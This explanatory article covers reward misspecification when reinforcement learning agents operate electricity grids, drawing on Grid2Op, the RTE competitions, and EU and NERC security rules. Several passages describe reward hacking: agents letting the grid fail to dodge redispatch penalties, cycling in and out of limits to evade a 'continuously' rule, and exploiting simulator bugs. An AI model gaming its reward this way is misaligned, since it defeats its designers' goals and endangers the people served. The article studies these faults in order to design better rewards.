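# Reward misspecification when reinforcement learning agents operate electricity grids

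## How grids fail and how a learning controller is rewarded

An electricity transmission grid is a network of high-voltage lines that carries power from power plants to the towns and industries that use it. A transmission system operator runs the grid and is responsible for its security. The operators in its control room watch the network around the clock and intervene when part of it nears a limit. In 2019 the French transmission system operator, RTE, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to test whether software could do part of this work on simulated grids.

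RTE wanted to test reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The agent learns to maximize its reward over time. The reward stands in for what the transmission system operator wants, roughly a secure supply at low cost. Where the reward differs from those goals, an agent can raise its reward by running the grid worse. Researchers call this mismatch reward misspecification.

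### Power, lines and limits

Generators feed power into the grid and loads draw it out. A load on the transmission grid is usually a whole town or a large factory, because the transmission system operator's responsibility generally ends at the transformer that lowers the voltage for local distribution. Lines run between substations, which house the transformers and the switches that join lines, generators and loads. Transmission lines work at 100,000 volts or more, compared with 120 or 240 in a home, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). The high voltage reduces the power lost as heat. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a line grows with the square of the current, so doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power and cuts the loss to a quarter.

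Operators must keep line flows, voltage and frequency within bounds across the whole grid at all times. In *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, the white paper for the 2020 competition, Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) explain that a line carrying too much current heats up, expands and sags, and that the current jumps to the ground if the line sags close enough. They trace the 2003 blackout in North America to this. Overheated transformers and cables can explode. Every line therefore has a thermal limit, and engineers track its loading, which is the flow divided by that limit. A line is overloaded when its loading exceeds 1.0. It can tolerate a short overload, but after a longer one, automatic equipment or an operator disconnects it, because losing the line temporarily is better than destroying it.

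Voltage must stay within about 10% of its nominal value. If nobody maintains it, it collapses and blacks out the system. Frequency, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, drops when generators produce less than consumers use and rises when they produce more. A deviation of more than about 2 hertz will probably bring down the entire grid.

Power spreads over all the available paths in a grid, with more of it on those of lower resistance, so nobody can send it from a chosen plant to a chosen town. When a line disconnects, the plants keep producing and the towns keep consuming, so the line's power moves to the remaining paths. Suppose three identical lines bring 300 megawatts to a city and each has a limit of 140. Each carries 100 megawatts, a loading of 0.71 (flow divided by limit). If lightning takes out one line, the other two carry 150 megawatts each, a loading of 1.07. Unless someone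 acts, one of those two eventually disconnects as well, and the last line must carry 300 megawatts, more than twice its limit. This is a cascading failure, a chain in which each disconnection causes the next. Because the loadings before the lightning strike did not show this risk, transmission system operators aim for N-1 security, a state in which the loss of any single element would leave the rest of the grid within its limits.

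### What an operator can do, and what it costs

Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies for an overloaded line from least to most costly. Topology actions are at the cheap end. An operator can switch a line in or out, or regroup the connections inside a substation. A substation contains several busbars, the metal bars to which its lines, generators and loads connect. Splitting the connections between two busbars instead of one turns the substation from a single junction into two separate ones, so power flows along different routes. These actions use existing equipment, and van der Sar and colleagues describe their cost as "negligible". They can still do harm, because switching out a line leaves one fewer path for power if another line fails.

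Redispatch comes next. The operator orders one power plant to produce more and another to produce less to reduce the flow on the overloaded line. An electricity market has already selected the plants by price, so changing the selection generally means buying more expensive power, and customers bear the cost. The ranking omits curtailment, which is an order to a wind or solar plant to produce less than the weather allows. Curtailment belongs close to redispatch because it also relieves a line by changing what plants produce, and it wastes energy that needed no fuel. Load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some consumers to save the rest of the grid, comes last because it disrupts homes and businesses.

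An experienced person can work from a ranking of outcomes, but an agent has to weigh a definite redispatch now against a possible loss of load later, which it can do only if the reward expresses both in the same unit. Whoever writes the reward therefore has to decide how much redispatch is equivalent to a given loss of load.

Researchers began applying reinforcement learning to grid operation largely because topology actions are cheap and underused. The number of possible configurations multiplies with every substation, and finding the best one is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the grid grows. Many conventional optimisation methods also treat the grid as a single snapshot, as van der Sar and colleagues point out, while an operator makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. In practice, operators rely on what worked before. This was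 effective when flows were predictable but is becoming less so as wind and solar power grow.

### One step in Grid2Op

Agents cannot learn by trial and error on a live grid, so RTE provides Grid2Op, an open-source simulator in which they can practise. Simulated time moves in steps, usually of five minutes, and an episode is a run of steps that may last a week, a month or longer. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Training adjusts this rule, typically by changing the weights of a neural network, to increase the rewards.

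At the start of the 18:00 step on a winter evening, with one line at a loading of 1.05, the agent receives an observation. It contains the output of every generator, the consumption of every load, the flow on every line, how the elements connect inside each substation, and how many steps each overloaded line has been over its limit. It does not contain future consumption or generation. The agent then chooses an action, such as moving two lines at one substation to the other busbar. By default, Grid2Op accepts a change at no more than one substation and one line per step, and it imposes a waiting time before the agent may change the same equipment again. If an action breaks these rules, the simulator replaces it with one that changes nothing.

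The simulator then works through the five minutes in a fixed order, set out in the mathematical description of Grid2Op. It reads the next values of consumption and scheduled generation from a prepared time series. It calculates a new output for each generator, allowing for any redispatch, curtailment or battery use that the agent ordered, and ends the episode if the generators physically cannot make the change. A power-flow solver then uses the new topology, generation and consumption to compute the flow on every line from the laws of electric circuits. If the solver finds no solution, the episode ends.

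Next the simulator imitates the protective equipment of a real grid by disconnecting any line whose flow is far too high or has been too high for too long. It repeats the power-flow calculation until no more lines disconnect, which is how a cascade unfolds in Grid2Op. It then records the new state, computes the reward, and gives the agent the reward and the observation for 18:05.

An episode ends early when any load or generator is disconnected or when the grid splits into separate islands, so one town without power counts the same as a national blackout. The competitions also simplify the task by having the simulator manage voltage and balance generation with load, so the agent deals mainly with line loading.

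One reward says little about a policy, because the split at 18:00 may clear the overload and cause a worse one at 19:00. The agent therefore learns to maximise the expected discounted return, the sum of all the rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return of the policy $\pi$, $r_0$ is the reward for the present step, $r_1$ is the reward for the next one, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the random outcomes that may occur while the agent follows that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward one hour (12 steps) ahead keeps 89% of its value, while a reward one day (288 steps) ahead keeps less than 6%. The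 penalty for a blackout tomorrow must therefore be about 18 times as large as an immediate penalty to carry the same weight in the agent's decision today.

Every Grid2Op environment comes with a reward, which users can replace with their own, as competitors often do. The competition organisers rank agents by a score. Kelly and colleagues observe that a reward should generally reflect the ultimate goal, which in the competitions is this score, but that a hand-crafted reward may produce a better agent in practice.

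### When the reward is wrong

The *Reward* page of Grid2Op's manual shows users how to write their own reward with an example that adds up the flow on all lines, which it describes as "not a good reward". The example's stated maximum is the sum of the thermal limits, which means every line running at a loading of 1.0. An agent that came near that maximum would have brought the grid to a point where the loss of one line overloads others. The page also notes that it can be difficult to compress everything that matters on a grid into one number.

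For a general definition there is Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill's *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Call the true objective $r$, which nobody can write down in full, and the reward that the designer did write down $\hat r$. Let $\pi^*_{r}$ and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ be the best possible policies for each, and let $J_r$ measure how well a policy does on the true objective. The written reward is misspecified in a given environment if

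$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r})<J_r(\pi^*_{r}).$$

A reward is misspecified if even an agent that maximised it perfectly would run the grid worse than it could be run. Whether a reward is misspecified depends on the environment. A reward that ignores the cost of redispatch does no harm while the agent can only switch lines and reconfigure substations, as in the 2019 competition. Once the agent can control power plants, as in the 2020 competition, the same reward may be misspecified.

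A reward can go wrong by leaving a quantity out. For example, a reward that counts only present line loading is as high for the grid in the three-line example above as for one that could survive the lightning strike. Grid2Op includes an optional reward that computes the highest flow after the loss of a line, but it covers only the one line the user names.

A reward can also include the right quantities but give one of them the wrong weight. If the penalty for shedding a megawatt of load is smaller than the penalty for redispatching one, the agent will learn to cut off consumers rather than change the output of power plants. Wrong weights are hard to spot because rewards accumulate. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 0.1 for each step with redispatch and 10 for a blackout, with no other rewards and no discounting. The blackout penalty is a hundred times larger, but if keeping the grid up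 takes 200 steps of redispatch, a little under 17 hours, the redispatch penalties add up to 20, and the agent does better by letting the grid fail at the start. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list misjudging how rewards accumulate as one of the common causes of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a misspecified reward.

The remaining fault is a proxy, a measurable stand-in, that does not always track its target. Average line loading, for example, is an unreliable proxy for security. Ten lines at 0.6 have a higher average than nine lines at 0.5 and one at 1.2, so an agent rewarded for a low average would choose the grid with the overload. A similar fault arises when a designer rewards a useful step towards the goal. A bonus for each reconnected line would encourage an agent to disconnect lines so that it could reconnect them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses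 a small mathematical model of this mistake. In the model, reaching the true goal brings a large reward, followed by a very long spell in an ordinary state, whereas the intermediate goal keeps bringing a twentieth of that reward for as long as the agent stays there. The best policy under the proxy is to stay at the intermediate goal forever.

This way of sorting faults goes back to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine faulty rewards across four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game), trained agents on them and measured the true objective. Their categories differ slightly, grouping ignored costs with failed proxies and adding a separate class for rewards that measure the right thing over too small an area, such as traffic speed near a single junction. The true objective suffered in five of the nine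 cases. The best-known case rewarded average speed instead of short journeys. Small neural networks learned to let a car merge onto the motorway, but larger ones learned to stop it on the slip road, which kept the average speed up and left its passengers stranded. The proxy and the true objective were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, so a strong correlation is weak evidence that a reward is safe to maximise.

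### Faults that lie elsewhere

An agent may also run a grid badly under a good reward if training was too short or dangerous situations were too rare for it to learn from. Some rewards are faithful but hard to learn from. One of Grid2Op's rewards stays at zero until the episode ends, then equals the share of steps completed. It measures survival exactly, but an agent that fails after three weeks gets no indication of which of some 6,000 actions caused the failure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes reward design as a trade-off between rewards like this and less faithful ones that are easier to learn from, which designers still settle largely by trial and error.

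Comparing the agent with a simple handwritten controller helps distinguish a bad reward from bad learning. When the handwritten controller runs the grid better, the learning failed if that controller also earns more reward, and the reward is at fault if it earns less. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a similar check on simulated robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward for walking or crawling, but two of the paper's authors judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the reward was at fault.

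The simulator can be wrong too. Grid2Op lets researchers train on a faster, less precise power-flow solver, and the simplest approximation in use neglects reactive power, the part of alternating current on which voltage depends. An agent trained that way can earn the maximum reward and still cause a voltage collapse, something its training never included. A better reward would not help if the simulator cannot compute the relevant quantity. When an agent exploits a bug, it is less clear whether the reward or the simulator is at fault. Some of the video-game agents that Pan and colleagues trained found a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level, where it could survive without firing, and the reward favoured exactly that behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat such cases as faults of the reward, for giving too much credit to the wrong behaviour. For a power grid, it makes more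 sense to treat them as faults of the simulator, since an exploit that depends on a bug would disappear on real equipment. Grid2Op's developers describe it as a research testbed that has not been tested in production.

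## The security rules a grid operator must meet

Lawmakers and regulators have put much of what a transmission system operator wants from its grid into written rules. In Europe the main text is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the guideline on electricity transmission system operation. Despite its name, it is binding across the EU, apart from some islands with separate grids. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. A transmission system operator has to meet these rules whatever software its operators use, so they offer a fairly objective way to test a reward, by checking whether breaking each requirement lowers it.

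### System states in Europe

Article 18 of the guideline defines five states. In the normal state, flows, voltages and frequency are within their limits, reserves are sufficient, and the grid would stay within its limits after any event on the contingency list, given the available remedial actions. A contingency is the unexpected loss of equipment such as a line or a generator.

In the alert state, flows and voltages are within limits, but at least one contingency would cause a violation that the available remedial actions could not fix. A shortage of reserves or a long frequency deviation can also put the system on alert. The emergency state begins when the system violates a limit, or when the transmission system operator loses essential monitoring or control tools for more than 30 minutes. Legally, a blackout means that the operator's area has lost more than half its demand or has had no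 voltage for at least three minutes. The restoration state covers the recovery.

Grid2Op ends the episode when a single load is lost, which is much stricter than this definition of a blackout. However, moving from the normal state to the alert state does not in itself affect the episode. That change is central to daily operation because transmission system operators must endeavour to stay in the normal state. Present flows alone do not show which of the two states the grid is in.

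A transmission system operator must simulate the contingencies on its list at least every 15 minutes. The list covers ordinary contingencies, typically the loss of one element, and some exceptional ones, in which several elements fail together from a common cause. If a storm makes it much more likely that a tower carrying two circuits will fall, the operator must add the loss of both circuits to the list. N-1 security can therefore cover more than single losses, and the contingencies it covers can change with the weather.

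The rule also allows a grid to be in the normal state when a contingency would overload a line for a while, provided that a remedial action is ready and there is time to carry it out. Engineers call such an action curative, and one taken before anything fails preventive. Under Article 35, the transmission system operator must take preventive action if it might not be able to react in time, or if the disturbance could spread to neighbouring grids. After an actual loss, it must return the grid to the normal state as soon as possible, treating the weakened grid as the new starting point. It need not comply with N-1 during switching or while it prepares and carries out remedial actions. Unless national rules differ, it is also exempt when the consequences would stay local.

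### Choosing a remedial action

The guideline lists more remedial actions than Kelly and colleagues rank. Besides topology actions, redispatch and load shedding, it includes adjusting transformers to steer power, switching equipment that raises or lowers voltage, and changing the flow on direct-current links.

Article 21 sets the criteria for choosing among remedial actions. The transmission system operator must activate the most effective and economically efficient actions, as close to real time as possible. It must also consider the risk that an action fails and prefer actions that leave the most capacity for trade between market zones. The risks to consider include short circuits caused by topology changes, so describing these changes as almost free is incomplete. If a reward does not penalize switching, an agent has no reason to avoid a switch that increases its reward only slightly.

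Under the guideline, cost matters only when the transmission system operator is choosing between remedies, with one exception. The operator may decide not to pay for a remedy if the violation has purely local consequences and needs no coordination with neighbours.

### Voltage, frequency and stability

For grids between 300,000 and 400,000 volts in continental Europe, the normal range is 0.90 to 1.05 times the reference voltage, or 360,000 to 420,000 volts with a 400,000-volt reference. The usual figure of 10% either way therefore sets the upper limit too high for these grids. For grids between 110,000 and 300,000 volts, the upper limit is 1.118 times the reference voltage. In Spain, if the transmission system operator requires power plants to stay connected at up to 1.0875 times the reference voltage, or 435,000 volts, it also takes that additional range into account. Operators can agree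 wider ranges for limited periods with the owners of connected plants. When voltage leaves its range, transmission system operators must bring it back by adjusting reactive power.

The frequency rules allow much smaller deviations than the 2 hertz that would probably bring down a grid. On the continental grid, the standard range is 50 millihertz either side of 50 hertz. A deviation above 100 millihertz for more than 5 minutes, or outside the standard range for more than 15 minutes, counts as an alert. A steady deviation above 200 millihertz counts as an emergency. The rules also cap the total time outside the standard range at 15,000 minutes a year, or just under 3%. A reward calculated one step at a time can't easily account for this yearly cap.

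A grid is stable if, in the seconds after a disturbance, its generators keep turning in step and its voltage and frequency settle at acceptable values. The power-flow solver in Grid2Op calculates only the settled state, so a reward based on its results contains no information about whether the grid would reach that state. European transmission system operators must assess stability at least once a year. If the grid would reach a stability limit before a thermal or voltage limit, they must assess it throughout operational planning and again after significant changes.

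Limits also apply to short-circuit current, the surge that circuit breakers must be able to interrupt. A topology action that joins two busbars can increase this current. The guideline allows deviations from these limits only during switching sequences.

The European guideline remains in force, and its latest consolidated version dates from 15 March 2021. ACER, the EU's agency of energy regulators, has sent the Commission a proposal for new rules on demand response and amendments to three existing electricity regulations, according to its *New network code demand response will further advance energy transition*. The guideline is one of those three regulations. The new rules were still in development in June 2026, according to CIGRE Electra's *From fragmentation to coordination*.

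### System operating limits in North America

NERC divides the duties of a European transmission system operator among several bodies. The closest equivalent is the Transmission Operator, which runs the lines. A balancing authority matches generation to consumption, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider area and sets the method for determining operating limits. NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* (FAC-011-4) contains the requirements for that method, and *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) covers the transmission system operator's duties during the day.

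System operating limits are the equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits that control rooms use to assess the grid before and after a contingency. This definition took effect on 1 April 2024 and appears in *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards.

Equipment has a normal rating and one or more higher emergency ratings, each with a set duration. With everything in service, flows should be within normal ratings. They may rise to an emergency rating only if the transmission system operator can return them to normal ratings within that emergency rating's duration. After the loss of any single generator, circuit, transformer, voltage-support device or pole of a direct-current link, flows must be within the applicable emergency ratings, and voltages within emergency limits. The grid must also remain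 stable, with no cascading failure. Reliability coordinators can add combinations of losses to these single losses, but the test for them is weaker. Lines may exceed their ratings, but there must be no instability, cascading failure or uncontrolled separation of the grid into parts.

The transmission system operator may plan to shed load manually after a contingency only when it has made every other available adjustment. No saving in redispatch costs can therefore justify shedding load. A reward that adds redispatch costs to a penalty for lost load can approximate this rule only if the penalty outweighs any realistic redispatch cost. NERC also bars reliability coordinators from relying on automatic load shedding for low voltage or low frequency when they set stability limits, so these schemes remain a last resort.

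When the grid exceeds a system operating limit, the transmission system operator must start its plan to correct the problem, but TOP-001-6 sets no fixed deadline for finishing. There is a deadline for an interconnection reliability operating limit, which is a system operating limit whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failure beyond the local area. The operator must not stay outside such a limit continuously for longer than its maximum time, $T_v$, after which the risk to the wider grid becomes unacceptable. According to ps-wiki's glossary entry *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*, $T_v$ cannot exceed 30 minutes.

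A reward that copied the word "continuously" from the rule would be open to exploitation. If it penalised an agent only after 30 unbroken minutes outside the limit, an agent acting every five minutes could spend five steps outside, return for one step to restart the clock, and repeat this all day without a penalty. A human operator would recognise this as evading the rule, but the agent would have no incentive to avoid it unless the reward also counted total time or severity.

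NERC requires an assessment of the grid's present and potential condition at least every 30 minutes, compared with every 15 minutes in Europe. Both intervals are too long to check every action of an agent that acts every five minutes. TOP-001-6 also requires balancing authorities to support frequency but doesn't give a figure. Neither standard makes low cost an objective.

Both standards will probably change soon. A revision project covers them and several others, so that operational assessments and real-time monitoring include wind, solar and battery plants that connect through power electronics. NERC's *Operational Studies Unofficial Nomination Form* (2025) gives 4 November 2026 as the deadline for filing the new standards with the regulator. On 27 August 2026, *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) listed FAC-011-5 among the drafts in recent ballots, but no successor to either standard among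 those with a future effective date. New standards need the regulator's approval and usually have a long lead time, so FAC-011-4 and TOP-001-6 are almost certainly still the versions that apply in late 2026. Effective dates differ within North America, and Alberta's version of FAC-011-4 does not take effect until 1 January 2028.

### Three lines at a loading of 0.7

Three equal parallel lines each have a limit of 100 megawatts and carry 70 megawatts, a loading of 0.7. If one disconnects, the other two carry 105 megawatts each, a loading of 1.05.

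Whether this is acceptable depends on the lines' short-term ratings and the transmission system operator's prepared actions, as well as the present loadings. If the lines have no short-term rating above 100 megawatts, the operator has to act before anything fails, because the rules would allow it no time to react afterwards. Moving 10 megawatts onto other routes would be enough, since the two remaining lines would then carry exactly 100 megawatts each. If each line can carry 110 megawatts for 20 minutes, the operator may leave the flows alone, as long as it has prepared an action that would remove the excess within that time. European and North American rules lead to the same answer here, although the European rules refer to short-term overloads and the North American rules to emergency ratings.

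This allowance does not make the grid secure after the first failure. Removing 10 megawatts clears the overload on the two remaining lines, and an agent rewarded for clearing overloads would stop there. But if another line failed, the last one would have to carry all 200 megawatts that are left, far more than it can. To restore N-1 security, the transmission system operator would have to remove another 90 megawatts, leaving the 110 that one line can carry for a short time, and have a further action ready to reduce the load to 100.

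A reward that reads only present loadings is the same in all these cases before the failure, and a stricter threshold does not solve the problem. If $n$ equal lines each have a loading of $\ell$, the loss of one leaves the others with a loading of

$$\ell'=\frac{n}{n-1}\,\ell.$$

With no short-term rating, the highest secure loading is 0.5 for two lines, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. If the reward penalised every loading above 0.67, the threshold would be right for three lines but too high for two. With ten lines, it would encourage the agent to buy redispatch that security does not require.

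An agent might still learn some caution if the simulator disconnects lines during training, because a cascading failure would reduce its later rewards. But it would weight each loss by how often it occurs. Suppose each of the three lines fails once a year on average. A year has 105,120 five-minute steps, so the chance that one of the lines fails in a given step is about 1 in 35,000. Even if every such failure caused a blackout, preventive redispatch would raise the agent's expected reward only if the blackout penalty were more than about 35,000 times the cost of one step of redispatch. The N-1 rule applies in full to every contingency on the list, however rare. Simulating failures more often than they really occur would make the agent more cautious, but how cautious would depend on the failure rate the designer chose.

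A more direct method is to simulate every listed contingency at every step and penalise any resulting violations. This takes one power-flow calculation per contingency, which adds up to a lot of computation over millions of training steps. At least one benchmark for grid agents has the same gap as the loading-based reward.

### Limits and costs

Most of these requirements are limits, many with a time allowance, and operators use cost mainly to choose among actions that respect them. But if a reward is badly weighted, a large enough saving can outweigh a violation. The table classifies each requirement, and "hard" means that it has no higher short-term limit.

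| Requirement | Europe | North America | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal limits | Short overloads where the equipment permits them | Normal ratings, with emergency ratings for set durations | Limit with a time allowance |
| N-1 | Any listed contingency, with remedial actions ready | Any single loss, within emergency ratings | Limit with a time allowance |
| Voltage | 0.90 to 1.05 on the largest continental lines; wider ranges for limited times by agreement | Normal and emergency limits, set by area | Limit with a time allowance |
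| Frequency | 50 millihertz either side of 50 hertz on the continent; larger deviations for limited times | Duty to support frequency; no figure in these two standards | Limit with a time allowance |
| Stability | No violation of stability limits | No violation of stability limits | Hard limit |
| Time to restore security | As soon as possible; 15 minutes for frequency | At most 30 minutes for interconnection limits; no fixed deadline for others | Hard limit where a deadline exists, otherwise a quantity to minimise |
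| Cost | Most economically efficient of the effective actions | Not an objective in these two standards | Quantity to minimise |

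## The score of the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Entrants in RTE's competitions submit trained agents, which the organisers run on unseen simulated scenarios and rank by a score. The organisers alone set the score, so it reflects their judgement of what good operation is worth. A gap between the score and the operating rules therefore matters as much as one between an entrant's reward and the score.

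### Line margins in 2019

The first competition ran for six weeks from May 2019, on a grid of 14 substations and 20 lines where agents could use only topology actions. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, describe a score that added up the spare capacity of every line. With $\rho_\ell$ for the loading of line $\ell$, their formula simplifies to

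$$\text{score}_t=\sum_{\ell}\max\left(0,\;1-\rho_\ell^2\right).$$

The score squared each line's loading, so the same reduction earned more on a busy line than on a lightly loaded one. Lowering a loading from 0.9 to 0.8 gained 0.17 points, while lowering one from 0.3 to 0.2 gained 0.05. The organisers wanted agents to free up capacity, which also reduces losses and slows the ageing of equipment. A cascading failure at any point cancelled the score for the whole scenario.

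At any single step, this score can favour a grid with an overload, as average line loading can. Nine lines at 0.5 and one at 1.2 score 6.75, while ten lines at 0.6 score 6.4. Only the risk of losing the whole scenario works against this. A line at 1.05 also scores the same as one at 1.5, so an agent trained on the score would learn nothing from reducing an overload without clearing it. The organisers pointed this out and called the score a poor reward to learn from. The second-placed team had trained on its own reward, which penalised overloads heavily.

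A single failure could lose a team the competition, so entrants concentrated on survival and did little to improve the flows. To measure what they had missed, the organisers ran the ten test scenarios under thousands of topologies and searched for the best sequence with full knowledge of the future. This sequence changed the topology every two or three steps, far more often than most of the agents did. On a scale where doing nothing earns 0 and the best sequence earns 100, the winning agent scored between 47 and 93.

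### The cost of an operating step

In 2020 the organisers held two competitions and scored agents on money instead of line margins. The rules of the second, on CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), count two operating costs, the energy lost as heat in the lines and redispatch. A transmission system operator has to buy the lost energy on the market. Redispatched energy is charged twice, because one plant produces more, another produces less, and the operator pays both. Topology actions are free, on the grounds that the operator owns the grid. The organisers justified the attention to redispatch by citing Germany, where it had recently added an avoidable €1 billion a year in costs.

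The current source code of Grid2Op also includes curtailment and batteries. The cost of one five-minute step is

$$c_t=\frac{p_t}{12}\left(L_t+R_t+C_t+S_t\right).$$

Here $L_t$ is the power lost in the lines, which the code calculates as generation minus consumption. $R_t$ is the sum of the absolute changes that redispatch makes to each plant's output, $C_t$ is the curtailed power, and $S_t$ is the power flowing into or out of batteries. All four are in megawatts, and dividing by 12 converts them to megawatt-hours. $p_t$ is the price of the marginal generator, which the code takes to be the most expensive one running.

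A hypothetical grid consumes 2,000 megawatts and loses 40 in its lines, and its most expensive running plant costs €80 per megawatt-hour. In one five-minute step, the agent shifts 50 megawatts from one plant to another, curtails 30 megawatts of wind and draws 10 from a battery. The shift counts as 100 megawatts because the changes at both plants are included. With the line losses, the total is 180 megawatts, or 15 megawatt-hours over the step, which costs €1,200. The shift between plants, known as redispatch, accounts for more than half of that cost.

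The formula uses a single price for every plant, so an agent has little reason to look for the cheapest pair of plants to redispatch. The agent pays more only if it starts a plant more expensive than any already running, which also raises the price of everything else. The formula can therefore rank two redispatch orders of the same size wrongly by the European guideline's test of economic efficiency.

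### The price of a blackout

If the grid fails before the week ends, CodaLab's rules charge for all the consumption in the remaining steps:

$$c_{\text{blackout}}(t)=\text{Load}(t)\times p(t)\times\beta,\qquad \beta>1.$$

The rules give no value for $\beta$. The organisers wanted agents to keep the grid running for as long as possible, and they penalised the lost time because safety comes first in a critical system. Because the penalty applies to every remaining step, an agent cannot avoid redispatch costs by letting the grid fail at the start, as it could under a small fixed penalty.

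The scoring code in Grid2Op's current documentation may differ from what the competition server ran in 2020. For each step remaining after a blackout, it multiplies the load in megawatts by the price of the most expensive plant on the grid, but doesn't divide by 12 to convert to megawatt-hours. This looks like a mistake, since the code for operating costs does make the conversion. In the example, if the €80 plant is also the most expensive on the grid, each step of blackout costs €160,000. Consumers would have used 167 megawatt-hours in that step, so the price is €960 per megawatt-hour, which makes $\beta$ in effect 12.

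Regulators usually judge outages by the value of lost load, an estimate of what consumers would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour. The competition's price instead follows the cost of generation, so it would fall if fuel became cheaper, even though an outage would do the same harm. The score also assumes that the whole grid stays dark until the end of the week. Suppose the agent cuts off a town using 20 megawatts at noon on the first day, and real operators would restore its power in an hour. Consumers would lose 20 megawatt-hours, but the penalty would be about €300 million, or €15 million per megawatt-hour. No official value of lost load could match both €960 and €15 million. CodaLab's rules state that real blackouts end and that the formula omits their wider economic damage for simplicity.

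The price of unserved energy matters most for a blackout near the end of the week. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, the design paper for the 2022 edition, that an agent that finishes a scenario will always score better than one that fails, because blackouts cost so much more than operation. This is right for early blackouts but not always for late ones. Suppose that finishing the example week requires shifting 50 megawatts between plants for 100 hours, which costs €800,000. If a blackout costs €160,000 a step, an agent that skips the redispatch and loses the grid 25 minutes before the end pays the same amount. The 2022 paper prices unserved energy at the current market price, with no multiplier. At that price, the agent could lose the grid five hours before the end and still pay slightly less. At €10,000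 per megawatt-hour, a single step of blackout would cost about €1.7 million, and finishing would be cheaper.

### From costs to points

Total costs could run to billions, which made agents hard to compare, so the organisers converted each week's cost to a scale with four fixed points. The costs below are for the example grid. They assume that consumption is constant and that an agent that does nothing loses the grid after three days.

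| Score | Reference case | Cost of the example week |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | Blackout at the first step | €322.6 million |
| 0 | Doing nothing | €184.6 million |
| 80 | Finishing the week, with the disconnection of overloaded lines switched off | €0.54 million |
| 100 | The same, with losses cut by 20% | €0.43 million |

The organisers calculate the reference cost for 80 points by simulating a grid whose lines can stay overloaded indefinitely. Lines in the competition cannot, so an agent may need redispatch to finish, which leaves its score a little below 80.

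The score is linear between the fixed points. Between 0 and 80, one point is worth €2.3 million, so the 100 hours of redispatch in the example lower an agent's score by about a third of a point, although they more than double the cost of running the grid that week. Above 80, one point is worth about €5,400. The organisers reserved the top 20 points because they also wanted agents to reduce costs, though they warned that 100 was probably out of reach in most scenarios.

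In an easy week, when doing nothing also avoids a blackout, an agent that finishes scores 0 unless it lowers costs. In *0 Score Issue*, a participant, djmax008 (2020), was surprised that their agent had completed a practice scenario and scored zero. One of the organisers replied that the agent had done no better than one that did nothing.

The current scoring code seems to contain another error, which affects the top of the scale. To calculate losses, it should subtract consumption from generation, but it reads the consumption data for both, so the losses come out as zero. A score of 100 then requires a week with no costs at all. A 20% cut in losses would raise the score in the example from 80 to 84, a fifth of the gain stated in the rules. If the 2020 server ran the same code, points for cutting losses were much harder to win than entrants knew.

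### The 2020 results

The second competition of 2020 drew more than 300 participants and had two tracks. On the Robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the Adaptability track, agents faced mixes of wind, solar and conventional power that they had not trained on. The organisers tested each agent on 24 separate weeks that entrants never saw, two from each month, and averaged the scores.

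*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' retrospective, reports that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 on Robustness and 51.06 on Adaptability. The runners-up scored 46.89 and 49.32 respectively. An agent could average at most 80 without reducing energy losses. The runner-up on Adaptability used no machine learning. Its program simulated a fixed list of 200 topology actions in order and finished less than two points behind Baidu, so the results on that track are little evidence of an advantage from learning itself.

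There were nine Robustness weeks that no agent completed, almost all in winter, when consumption is high. There were also seven Adaptability weeks that no agent completed, all with a high share of renewables. The organisers judged three of these seven impossible because the grid started with too many overloads, and they recommended filtering out such starts in future.

They also found the scale too harsh around zero, where an agent could lose up to 20 points for failing a few steps sooner. This happens when doing nothing leads to an early failure. If doing nothing fails after 15 steps, the whole range from 0 to −100 is spread over those 15 steps, and an agent that fails three steps sooner scores −20. Three steps are only 15 minutes, which is negligible in a week of 2,016 steps.

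None of the agents won the 20 points for cutting losses, and the organisers wondered how hard the task was and how large an incentive it needed. The incentive is unlikely to have been too small, since a euro saved above 80 points counts more than 400 times as much as one saved below. More likely, handwritten rules kept the incentive from affecting what the agents did. All the top ten teams used such rules, for example doing nothing while no line was near its limit. An agent following that rule leaves the grid alone for most of the week, when it could be rerouting power to reduce losses.

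### Training on survival

The rules on CodaLab let entrants use any reward and called reward design an important part of the competition. Baidu's team used the simplest one available, based only on how long the agent survived. That reward leaves out losses, redispatch and everything else in the operating cost, yet the agent beat others trained on more elaborate rewards.

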